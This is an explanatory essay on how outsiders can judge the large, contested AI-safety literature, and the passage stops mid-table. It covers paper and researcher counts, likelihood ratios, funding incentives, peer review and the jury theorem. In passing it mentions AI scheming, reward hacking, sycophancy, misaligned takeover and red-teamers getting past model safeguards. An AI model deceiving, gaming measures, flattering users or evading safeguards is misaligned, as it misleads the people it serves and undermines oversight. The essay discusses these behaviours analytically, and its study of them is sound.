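# Does the size of the AI-safety literature count against it, and how can an outsider judge a large contested literature?

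## How large is the AI-safety literature, and what do people infer from its size?

AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from artificial-intelligence systems. People in the field work at universities, AI companies, government institutes and charities, and they produce conference papers, policy reports, books and many forum posts. The field ranges from everyday engineering, such as stopping a chatbot from giving instructions for making a weapon, to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Specialists dispute many of the field's conclusions, especially those about existential risk.

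An outsider is anyone who must form a view of a field without the training or time to evaluate most of its work. That covers nearly every minister, journalist and voter who has to think about AI. Outsiders can still see that the literature is big and that many of its contributors agree with each other, so they naturally use those two facts as a shortcut. Some take the size as a sign of substance, and others take it as a sign of a bandwagon. It helps to know how big the literature is before asking who is right, but the available counts, for nearly the same years, differ by a factor of about two hundred.

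### Counting papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that maps research output. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI-safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO trained a machine-learning model to recognise safety articles and ran it over a database of hundreds of millions of publications. ETO describes its definition as very broad, covering safety, security and anything commonly linked to them. It also warns that the results include false positives, and the count excludes articles that appeared only in Chinese.

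American organisations produced 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024, according to newer ETO figures. That was 21% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 56,000. In the older edition, American organisations had 30% of 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newer edition includes 2024, a much busier year for the field, instead of 2018, yet its American count is lower. The data or method has therefore probably changed, so the difference between 45,000 and 56,000 is not good evidence of growth.

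ETO's list of the most productive companies gives some idea of how broadly it defines AI safety. Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances, ranks eighth with 93 articles. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, are not in the top ten, though most people would think of them first.

Narrower counts start from conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning. The three most prominent are ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers they accepted from 2019 to 2026 and classed 2,328 as AI safety. That count excludes papers it classed as fairness, ordinary reliability or general capabilities work. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not yet including NeurIPS).

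Silva (2026), working with Serena Oduro, did something similar in *Whose Safety?* for 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They set out to critique safety research by checking whether it pays any attention to harm to Black communities, and found that it almost never does. They also counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. A language model first screened every paper and kept 3,172 as possible safety work. A second pass kept the 2,182 it judged to have safety as at least a co-equal goal. The same definition applied to the same papers can therefore yield either total, depending on how strictly the classifier applies "about safety". The second judgement was also the least reliable. When Silva had a different language model repeat it, the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because most papers pass the test.

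| Where the counters looked | Years | Safety papers | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research with English titles and abstracts (ETO) | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% of AI research |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Ten AI conferences (Silva) | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

The two conference counts agree closely where they overlap. For 2025, one classifies 6.1% of accepted papers as safety and the other 6.4%. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both counts include the same three big conferences, used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and sorted papers into nearly the same four classes. If DeepSeek's models classify safety papers oddly, both counts will be skewed in similar ways.

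ETO's number is so much larger mostly because it covers far more research. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's pool holds something over two million articles. The three conferences accepted 22,661 papers between 2019 and 2023, about a hundredth as many, and 215 of those were on safety. Safety work therefore makes up about 2% of ETO's pool and about 1% of the conference papers, so the shares are much closer together than the totals.

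The remaining differences between counts come from how safety is defined, and they can be large. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier sorted papers from many of the same conferences, using a wide definition of safety that includes robustness (whether a system keeps working on unusual inputs) and the explanation of a model's outputs. Silva checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety against the newer labels. Only 27.3% were still labelled safety, while nearly a third were labelled reliability research and another third general machine learning. Neither set of labels was wrong, because each used a different definition of safety.

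All of these counts leave out books and forum posts, and the conference counts also leave out preprints, workshop papers and institutional reports. For an outsider, these omissions matter more than the choice of definition. They would matter little in most sciences, but in AI safety they exclude much of the argument, because the field grew up largely outside universities and people worked out many of its central ideas on websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. For example, the counts omit *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Three critics of the field, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), chose it in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* as the nearest thing to a canonical case for AI catastrophe.

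### Counting people

Counts of the people working on AI safety are even rougher. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, once estimated that around 400 people worldwide worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000 (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*). A tally of known safety organisations, complete to September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same method gave 400 for 2022. Higher estimates run to a few thousand.

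The tally counts people employed at organisations with a safety label. It therefore misses academics who work on safety full-time in ordinary computer-science departments, and includes some people at broad institutes who work on other questions. The company figures show how uncertain the numbers are. The tally counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic. In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist asked the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai to search LinkedIn profiles, company pages and news articles, and it found 119 safety staff at Anthropic and 373 across Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The column, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that all of these companies except xAI, which did not reply, called the estimates too low, though none offered a better number.

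Any head count also goes out of date quickly. By one estimate, fellowships in technical safety research will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, more than the entire 2025 head count, though some will go on to other work. The evidence supports little more than a rough estimate that the field is in the low thousands and growing.

### One name, many claims

Even an outsider who read the whole literature could not reach a single verdict on it, because "AI safety" covers claims that have little in common except a worry about AI.

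Some claims in the literature are modest, such as "this model can be made to misbehave". Red-teaming researchers test such claims by deliberately looking for inputs that get past a model's safeguards. A successful attack settles the question, because anyone with access to the model can try it again. Interpretability researchers make claims about what happens inside a network when it produces an answer, which are harder to check but still concern existing systems. Other claims concern society. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts, discusses jobs, human autonomy and the environment as well as malfunctions and malicious use. The report acknowledges that systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remains limited for the vast majority of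 risks.

At the far end of the range, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if companies build superhuman AI with anything like present training methods, it will have preferences alien to ours and will kill everyone in pursuing them. Nobody can test this directly until such a system exists, so the case rests on theory, analogy and hints from today's models.

A person can consistently accept one end of the literature and reject the other, as Barnett and colleagues do. They regard the extinction thesis as closer to theology than to science, yet they find sycophancy (a model flattering its user) and reward hacking (a model scoring well on a measure without doing the task behind it) concerning, and they expect the most plausible future risks to resemble these problems. Silva also criticizes "AI safety" but would reject different parts of it, faulting the research as too narrow because it treats engineered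 weapons and loss of control as catastrophes but racial discrimination as outside its scope.

The papers are also spread very unevenly over these claims. In Silva's set, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) account for 72% of safety papers. In the same set, 28 of 2,182 papers (1.3%) cover four topics close to the catastrophic scenarios: deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and "control", which means keeping a model in check even if it is hostile. These topics have a larger share in the classification of the three big conferences, but still only about 4%.

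Many interpretability researchers chose their subject because they fear a catastrophe, and a topic label doesn't show that. But fearing a catastrophe is different from publishing an argument that one is likely, and a paper on a better way to read a network's internals doesn't make that argument. When someone points to thousands of safety papers in support of the extinction thesis, most of those papers take no position on it.

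### Three inferences from size

People can draw at least three conclusions from the size of a literature like this, whether or not anyone has defended them in print.

Some people infer that so much work must rest on something. Thousands of trained people have chosen this subject over others, and the big conferences reject 70 to 80% of submissions, so the safety papers they accept have passed a selective review. By ETO's figures, the average safety article has 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general.

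*So much writing suggests padding, or a movement that sustains itself.* On this view, once a field has its own funders, fellowships and forums, it will keep producing text whether or not its founding worry was sound. Its members will also cite one another, which would explain the citation figures just as well. Silva comes close to this view, describing the safety community as insular and, following earlier work by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, as having shared commitments and overlapping funders. But Silva argues from the community's history and networks, and does not use the number of papers as evidence.

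The conference data allow a partial test of the claim that the literature comes from a self-sustaining movement. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had one. The dedicated organisations are publishing more each year, but most of the growth comes from researchers with no visible tie to them. The search for ties used a fixed list of organisations and probably missed around a tenth of the affiliations, far too few to change this result. The claim therefore fits the conference papers poorly. It may better fit the forum posts and books, where most of the argument about extinction takes place.

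*Nobody can check it all, so it may be ignored.* On this view, outsiders have no duty to engage with a body of work too big to inspect, whether or not the field is right. The view is more appealing because the arguments are scattered. Barnett and colleagues complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to", though they go on to respond to the Yudkowsky and Soares book at length. But if outsiders can't check the work, one could equally conclude that they ought to defer to the people in the field.

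There is a standard tool for sorting out inferences of this kind, the likelihood ratio. It is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable the same observation is if the claim is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose you want to know whether a neighbour is out, and you notice that her car is gone. The car is gone nine times in ten when she is out, and three times in ten when she is at home, because her son borrows it. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.3, which is 3. You multiply your earlier odds by this ratio, so if you thought it was an even bet that she was out, it is now three to one. Then you notice that her hall light is on. The light runs on a timer and comes on every evening whether or not she is at home, so its ratio is 1 however bright it is, and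 you have learned nothing about where she is.

In these terms, people who say "so much work must rest on something" mean that a literature of this size is more probable if the field's claims are true than if they are false, a ratio above 1. Those who suspect padding put the ratio below 1. Those who would ignore the field give no ratio and say only that working one out would take a lot of effort. The ratio also depends on the claim. The ratio for "this model can be made to misbehave", on which Silva's set alone has 422 red-teaming papers, may be very different from the ratio for "AI will probably cause human extinction".

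## Does the amount of writing count for or against a field?

The size of a literature is evidence about a claim only to the extent that true and false claims attract different amounts of writing. An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose you give some claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. You think a large literature would arise with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and the claim rises to about 14%:

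$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.6} \approx 0.14$$

If a true claim instead had a 0.5 probability of producing a large literature, and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would be 0.5 divided by 0.6, or about 0.83. The claim's probability would then fall from 10% to about 8.5%.

Neither change is big, and more papers don't make either one bigger unless they alter one of the two probabilities. The effect would be large only if false claims hardly ever attracted large literatures. If a true claim had a 0.9 chance of attracting one and a false claim had a 0.09 chance, the probability of the claim in question would rise from 10% to about 53%. But 0.09 is hard to accept, given how many books have been written about astrology.

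### What money and fashion do to the ratio

Here is one way the figures of 0.9 and 0.6 could come about, again with invented numbers. Call a subject well supplied if it has money, public interest and an easy way to publish. Suppose a well-supplied subject always ends up with a large literature and any other subject gets one a fifth of the time, whether or not its main claim is true. Suppose also that seven in eight true claims are well supplied, but only half of false ones. Then a large literature arises with these probabilities:

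$$\text{if true: } \tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.9 \qquad \text{if false: } \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.6$$

Now you learn that the subject is well supplied. A large literature was going to appear either way, so the ratio for volume is 1, and the thousands of papers add nothing to what you already knew. Real subjects are less clear-cut, so the ratio usually moves towards 1 without reaching it.

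The money and interest may still be evidence. In the example, true claims are 1.75 times as likely as false ones to be well supplied, which would raise the claim's probability from 10% to about 16%. But that evidence is only as good as the reasons funders and the public had for their judgement. A foundation's decision to fund the work carries some information if it first spent a year examining the arguments, but none if it would have paid regardless of what it found.

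AI safety now attracts many people. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" among students. In a 2024 paper quoted in the article, she and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why academics were taking up one branch of interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers can also post papers on preprint servers and essays on forums without waiting for approval.

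Most of this writing would probably exist even if the extinction thesis were false. AI systems became commercially important and started to misbehave in public, which is enough to create jobs and student interest in fixing them. The likelihood ratio that volume provides for the extinction thesis is therefore probably close to 1, or perhaps a little above it, since some people entered the field because they had examined the arguments and found them good. Their judgement may not be a fair sample, though, because people who find the arguments weak rarely make a career of them.

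### When volume would justify a discount

A large literature counts against a claim if and only if it is more likely to arise when the claim is false than when it is true. People who suspect padding often argue something weaker, that the field would have written all these papers whether or not it was right. In that case the two probabilities are equal, which is a good reason to ignore the volume but not to lower one's estimate of the claim.

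To get a ratio below 1, a critic needs a reason why a false claim would generate more writing than a true one. One possible reason is that a few good studies may settle a true claim that is easy to test, while the defenders of a false claim keep writing to explain away each failure. Another is that a company with a weak case may pay for research to keep a question open. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how industries facing regulation pushed biased science to cast doubt on risks and delay action. Many sponsored papers finding a product harmless could be more likely if the product is harmful, because the maker of a harmless product has less need to pay for them.

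Neither reason fits the extinction thesis well. Nobody can settle it with a few quick studies, so people would keep arguing about it even if it were true. Industry-funded doubt would mostly add to the writing against the thesis. A critic might still show that the field's theorists have kept repairing a theory whose predictions failed. But the critic would have to read the theory and its repairs, and the evidence would be the failed predictions, not the number of papers.

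### Homeopathy and climate science

Scientists have rejected the core claim of homeopathy and accepted the core claim of climate science, yet both fields have large literatures, so an outsider can learn little from volume alone. Homeopaths have published books and journals for two centuries. They claim that a substance that causes a symptom can cure it when diluted, and that further dilution makes the remedy stronger. A common strength, 30C, means thirty successive dilutions of one part in a hundred, or one part in $10^{60}$. A mole of any substance has about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules, so a 30C pill almost certainly contains none of the original substance. In careful trials, homeopathic remedies do no better than placebos.

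Most colds and many other complaints get better without treatment, so a homeopath sees a steady stream of patients who took a remedy and recovered, and each can become a case report. Practitioners and manufacturers also have a financial reason to publish, and they have an audience. All of this would happen whether or not the pills worked, so the thousandth favourable case report, like the first, has a likelihood ratio near 1.

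Climate science has a far larger literature than AI safety, and its core claim, that human emissions of greenhouse gases are the main cause of recent warming, is sound. It too has money and public attention, because governments need to know what the climate will do. They would have paid for a good deal of research even if the answer had turned out to be reassuring. People accept the claim because of evidence such as the measured absorption of infrared radiation by carbon dioxide and the agreement between separate temperature records, rather than the amount of research.

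False claims can attract large literatures, as in homeopathy, and so can true ones, as in climate science, so the number of papers alone doesn't settle whether a field is right. Two hand-picked fields can't show the ratio of true to false claims among those with large literatures. Estimating it would require a sample of claims chosen without regard to whether they were true, and a count of how many true and false ones had attracted large literatures.

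### Tractable problems and rewarded answers

If volume is a poor guide, an outsider needs another way to judge whether to trust a field. In *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor Vladimir_M (2011) suggests two questions that have stayed in circulation on the forum: whether a field still has tractable problems, and whether ideology or money rewards particular answers.

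Whether a field has tractable problems affects what its researchers produce. If competent people can solve interesting problems, they can build careers that way and don't need to invent clever-looking nonsense. If the field has reached a dead end, researchers are unlikely to say so and resign, so they keep producing work that looks like scholarship. Vladimir_M cites the Bogdanoff brothers, who earned doctorates and published theoretical physics papers that several credentialed physicists could not distinguish from nonsense.

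The question about rewards concerns what happens to a researcher who reaches an unwelcome answer. Vladimir_M considers bad incentives the more serious problem. Without tractable problems, a field may inflate small contributions but keep a sound core. With strong ideological or financial pressure, the core itself may be missing. The post applies both questions to several fields:

| Field | Tractable problems? | Ideology or money at stake? | Vladimir_M's verdict |
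|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | No clear approach | Strongly | Very bad, like an imitation of science |
| Intelligence research and behavioural genetics | Many | Strongly | Full of work that serves an agenda |
| Nutrition | Few that anyone can study soundly | Weakly | Mostly nonsense, with a few good results |
| Climate science | Unclear | Strongly | Contrarians deserve a hearing |

These questions are sensible, but Vladimir_M drew them from personal observation and tested neither. A test would need a list of fields whose soundness we know independently, and a count of how often the heuristics classified them correctly. Picking examples afterwards is much weaker evidence, because the person picking already has an opinion about macroeconomics, and the heuristic may match that opinion only because the same person came up with both.

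The heuristics also seem to cast doubt on some sound fields. Vladimir_M could not think of one ideologically charged field with reliably sound scholarship. A reader offered research on smoking, asbestos and pesticides as counterexamples, because the most respected academics were right even though companies had a great deal to lose. Evolutionary biology and vaccine research may be others. Another reader pointed out that some schools of psychology never ran the many easy, useful experiments available to them, so tractable problems don't guarantee good work.

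Climate science is the most instructive case in the table because the heuristic about ideology casts doubt on a field whose core claim is sound. One reader, a former sceptic, reported checking four of the contrarians' arguments, including one about the reliability of the temperature record, and finding that the academics were right each time. Vladimir_M replied that the target was mainly the many papers that link climate change to some other topic because the subject is fashionable. That may be fair. A popular field can attract a lot of weak work on side topics while its core stays sound, which is another reason an outsider can't learn much from the total number of papers.

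Even when the heuristics work, an outsider can use them only to decide how much weight to give a field's opinion. If researchers would have reached the same conclusion regardless of the truth, their conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. The outsider should then return to their earlier view and look at the arguments.

### Does AI safety have tractable problems?

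Much AI-safety research can be tested against results. Red-teamers get quick results that others can reproduce. People who develop alignment training face a further check, because companies use their methods in products and customers complain when a chatbot ignores instructions. This exposure to practical failure is more useful to an outsider judging the field than many more papers would be.

The extinction thesis does badly here because nobody can run the decisive experiment. Any claim that an advanced system is safe has a similar problem. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that ordinary AI researchers show what a system can do, whereas alignment researchers have to show what it will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave or when the system is hiding something. No finite set of tests can cover every input, so even a perfect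 score doesn't establish that the system is safe.

Navaie also checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers for practices one would want in such a field. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations in some depth. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% confidence interval for the share that did is 0 to 27.8%, which Navaie considers enough to conclude that independent verification is uncommon.

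The conclusion is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it. One person coded all ten papers, and there was no comparison group of papers from elsewhere in AI. The test for verification is also poorly suited to new papers, since a paper usually appears before anyone else could replicate it. It would be more informative to take papers two or three years old and count how many of their central findings other teams have tried to reproduce.

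### Who rewards which answers in AI safety?

Philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a small number of donors. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what the foundation calls "navigating transformative AI". A small group of like-minded donors also pays for much of the training of new researchers. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and regards AI as one of the largest risks to humanity. Transformer is itself funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, so it had some incentive not to cover the subject.

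Donors who fear an AI catastrophe tend to fund people who take the fear seriously. This can shape a literature even if everyone is honest, because a researcher who concludes that the risk is negligible is also arguing against their own grant. Loyalty to a movement adds to the pressure, especially when colleagues are also friends and housemates, which Transformer says is true of many safety researchers in the San Francisco area. It also quotes a paper on "scheming" (an AI system covertly pursuing its own goals), which warns that concerned researchers may over-interpret ambiguous behaviour as a sign of rogue AI.

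Some evidence suggests that the loyalty has limits. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about how they expected AI to go wrong and what the community should do about it. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to standard views than expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure a field, but they do show that dissent doesn't automatically lead to expulsion. Most conference papers on safety also have no visible tie to these donors, whose influence probably matters most for work that argues that AI could cause human extinction.

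The AI companies are a larger interest group, and it is harder to say which way they influence the literature. They have an obvious reason to play down the dangers of their products. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may stop companies from properly investigating or publicising findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Outsiders can't easily do this research themselves because, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes, technology companies control the data about their products and pay for much of the research on them.

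A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that most of their comments concerned appearances. The employee said researchers learned to avoid projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This is anonymous testimony about one company, so it can't show how common the practice is. If it is common, the missing papers are mostly ones with worrying results, and the published literature makes AI look safer than the companies know it to be. In that case, an outsider who discounted the field's warnings because of corporate bias would be correcting in the wrong direction.

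The companies may also gain from sounding alarmed. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for executives warning that AI could be catastrophic and then presenting their own company as the one responsible enough to build it. The warning also advertises the power of the product. It is hard to say whether this incentive outweighs the incentive to hide bad results. The answer may differ by topic, since a company might talk freely about a hypothetical superintelligence but keep quiet about a defect in the model it is selling.

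Money also reaches the debate over how to regulate AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* examined a 2024 article on basing AI policy on scientific evidence and found that five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Much more money goes into politics. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in April 2026, reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, claims to have raised $140 million. That money pays for campaigns rather than papers, but it affects which arguments an outsider hears.

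Readers cannot assume that philanthropists exaggerate and companies minimise, then split the difference, because the two groups are too entangled. OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of superintelligence, and people move between the companies and the charities that evaluate them. Transformer quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, as saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong.

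AI safety and its critics therefore both do badly on the question about rewards. Vladimir_M's heuristics imply giving less weight to the unsupported opinions of anyone with a stake in the matter, which includes nearly everyone who has studied it closely.

### Peer review against forum votes

Much of the argument about AI catastrophe appeared on forums, where readers comment and vote, without going through peer review. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to other specialists and publishes it only if they are satisfied. An outsider therefore can't rely on peer review to sort the good work from the bad in much of this literature, whoever paid for it.

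Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that this was a mistake. He takes the risk seriously, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. His argument is that when many groups have badly wanted to get a practical question about how to organise themselves right, and have settled on the same answer, a small community should not expect to do better by reasoning from scratch. Almost every academic discipline has wanted a good way to establish what is true and has settled on peer review.

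He then explains that forum votes are a poor substitute because many voters are not experts. Voters also can't stop a post from being published, so its author has less reason to fix a flaw they find. If a dispute in the comments goes unresolved, the post stays up and few people read the dispute. Cohen thinks weak claims gain acceptance in stages. Someone writes a post giving an intuition for a claim, and readers agree that it's worth looking into. After enough people have said so, the claim starts to sound plausible, and researchers begin projects that assume it is true. Nobody has checked the claim at any stage, so a false one could gain acceptance as easily as a true one.

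His example is the claim that an advanced AI trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone. He thinks this is false, and he could find no peer-reviewed defence of it. But he had published a peer-reviewed argument that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners (systems trained to maximise a reward) would very likely kill everyone under certain conditions. He concludes that policymakers should rely on claims that have passed outside review, and that researchers should still investigate forum ideas that would be important if true and try to turn them into papers that can pass review.

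This seems right as advice for an outsider with little time, because it cuts the literature down a great deal without dismissing the extinction thesis. But it depends on what reviewers can check, as a dispute over Cohen's own work shows. He complained that forum readers had ignored a theorem he had published at a leading conference on AI theory. By his summary, it showed that a certain kind of agent will not aim to kill everyone. A sympathetic reader replied that the theorem's assumptions made it much less relevant to real systems, and that academic reviewers tend to reward this kind of work. Cohen rejected part of the reader's description of those assumptions. Reviewers can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but they are less well placed to say whether future AI systems will satisfy them, which is what most of the disagreement about catastrophe concerns.

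Peer review in AI also works poorly. According to Transformer, overworked reviewers have delegated so much of their reviewing to ChatGPT that the ICML conference extended its ethics policy to condemn the practice. Machine-learning researchers, whatever their views, now post preprints first, and their colleagues have often read the important papers before a conference accepts them. This weakens Cohen's appeal to convention, because the convention in the field is changing.

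### How closed is the field?

The wider complaint is that safety researchers mostly talk to each other. Transformer argues that the field avoided academia's delays by building its own system of training, funding and publication, but lost much of its outside scrutiny. Specialists in language processing, for example, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the academic literature and reinvent existing methods. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) thought the safety community was probably prejudiced against traditional academia because it believed much of the good research came from elsewhere.

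Some insiders agree. According to Transformer, a 2024 survey asked 17 prominent safety experts about the community's mistakes, and their main complaints were overly theoretical argument and insularity. These are apparently the same experts as in *Big Picture AI Safety*. The Transformer article, from April 2026, is mostly about politics and argues that the movement won't get the laws it wants until it appeals to people who worry about jobs, children and data centres. That could well be true, but it wouldn't show that the movement is wrong about the risk.

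Attempts to measure this insularity have so far looked mainly at the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned with bias, fairness and present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This figure is inflated because they classified researchers by the papers they had written, so writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors towards the "safety" label. Ethics researchers also worked mostly with each other, with 68.2% of their collaborations inside their own field, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers.

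*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looked at what the papers discuss and found that 95.4% did not engage with the other field at all. It is hard to know whether that is unusual without a figure for other pairs of neighbouring fields, since a paper on the internal workings of a network, for example, would rarely have reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Insularity also isn't peculiar to safety research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found greater insularity in AI papers funded by the largest technology companies.

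An outsider most needs to know how often competent people with no stake in the field have examined its main arguments and tried to refute them. Neither of the safety-and-ethics studies measures this. If it seldom happens, a false argument is more likely to survive, so an argument's survival is weaker evidence that it is true. Readers should then give the field's agreement less weight, but this doesn't show that its conclusions are wrong.

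### Are journals too slow?

Safety researchers reply to this that the subject moves too fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years feel they can't stand around writing.

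The slowness of peer review is a good reason to publish some work without it. If a team finds a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people are using, it should tell the company that day, and the model might be obsolete by the time a journal published the finding. Slowness is a much weaker reason for the general arguments about extinction, some of which are more than twenty years old and have had time to go through review. Researchers can also post a preprint immediately and submit the same paper to a conference, as most machine-learning researchers do.

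Speed may not be the main reason. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. According to Transformer, he tended to get three answers: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last answer concerns time, and the first essentially describes insularity.

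Some people in the field are trying to make review both fast and careful. In early 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research in *an alignment journal coming soon*. They hope to publish papers about a month after submission. The plans in *an alignment journal features and policies* include paying reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and publishing a reviewer's account of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. An outsider could learn much more from that account than from knowing only that the paper was accepted. The organisers share much of Cohen's diagnosis. They say that forum feedback is uneven and that only the most popular posts get deep expert review.

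The journal's organisers want reviewers from neighbouring disciplines as well as from the alignment community, and its value to outsiders will depend heavily on how many they recruit from those other disciplines. Philanthropists will fund it, so the questions about funding will apply to it too. It is due to start with theoretical work, and the organisers have no plans yet to publish replications of experiments, so the independent checks that Navaie found missing would still have to come from somewhere else.

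## How much does it prove that many people agree?

Relying on peer review means trusting a few specialists at a time. Counting how many specialists agree is quicker, and people on every side of the AI debate do it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for global coordination to halt the race towards superhuman AI, claims a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat. Its evidence includes a statement signed by hundreds of prominent people, a survey of AI researchers and remarks by the heads of AI companies. How much such agreement proves depends on how reliable each person is and how they came to agree.

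### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a group is more reliable than its members. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Suppose each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the right answer, and votes for the answer they believe. Suppose also that the votes are independent, meaning that, given which answer is right, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

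Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

Suppose 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time in a group of three and about 2% in a group of 101. Anyone who cites a majority therefore needs a separate reason to think its members do better than chance. People can check engineers' record of judging whether bridges are safe, but nobody has a record of predicting whether a new technology will cause human extinction.

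The theorem can also overstate the evidence from a vote, because it assumes that people make their mistakes independently, and real people don't. If voters are right 60% of the time, each vote for a claim multiplies its odds by 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Only the margin matters, so a vote of 51 to 50 is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion, while a vote of 61 to 40 would multiply the odds by about 5,000. It would be absurd to become that confident because 61 out of 101 moderately reliable people agreed.

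### Ten opinions from a thousand people

If two researchers learned a subject from the same book and the book is wrong, both will be wrong, so asking the second does little to correct the first. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out how much this matters when people give numerical estimates.

Suppose you average $n$ estimates. Each has an error with variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of how large the errors tend to be), and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the average then has this variance:

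$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number, which is how many independent opinions would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. It cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10 here, so a million people with the same correlation would also count as about 10.

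| People asked | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
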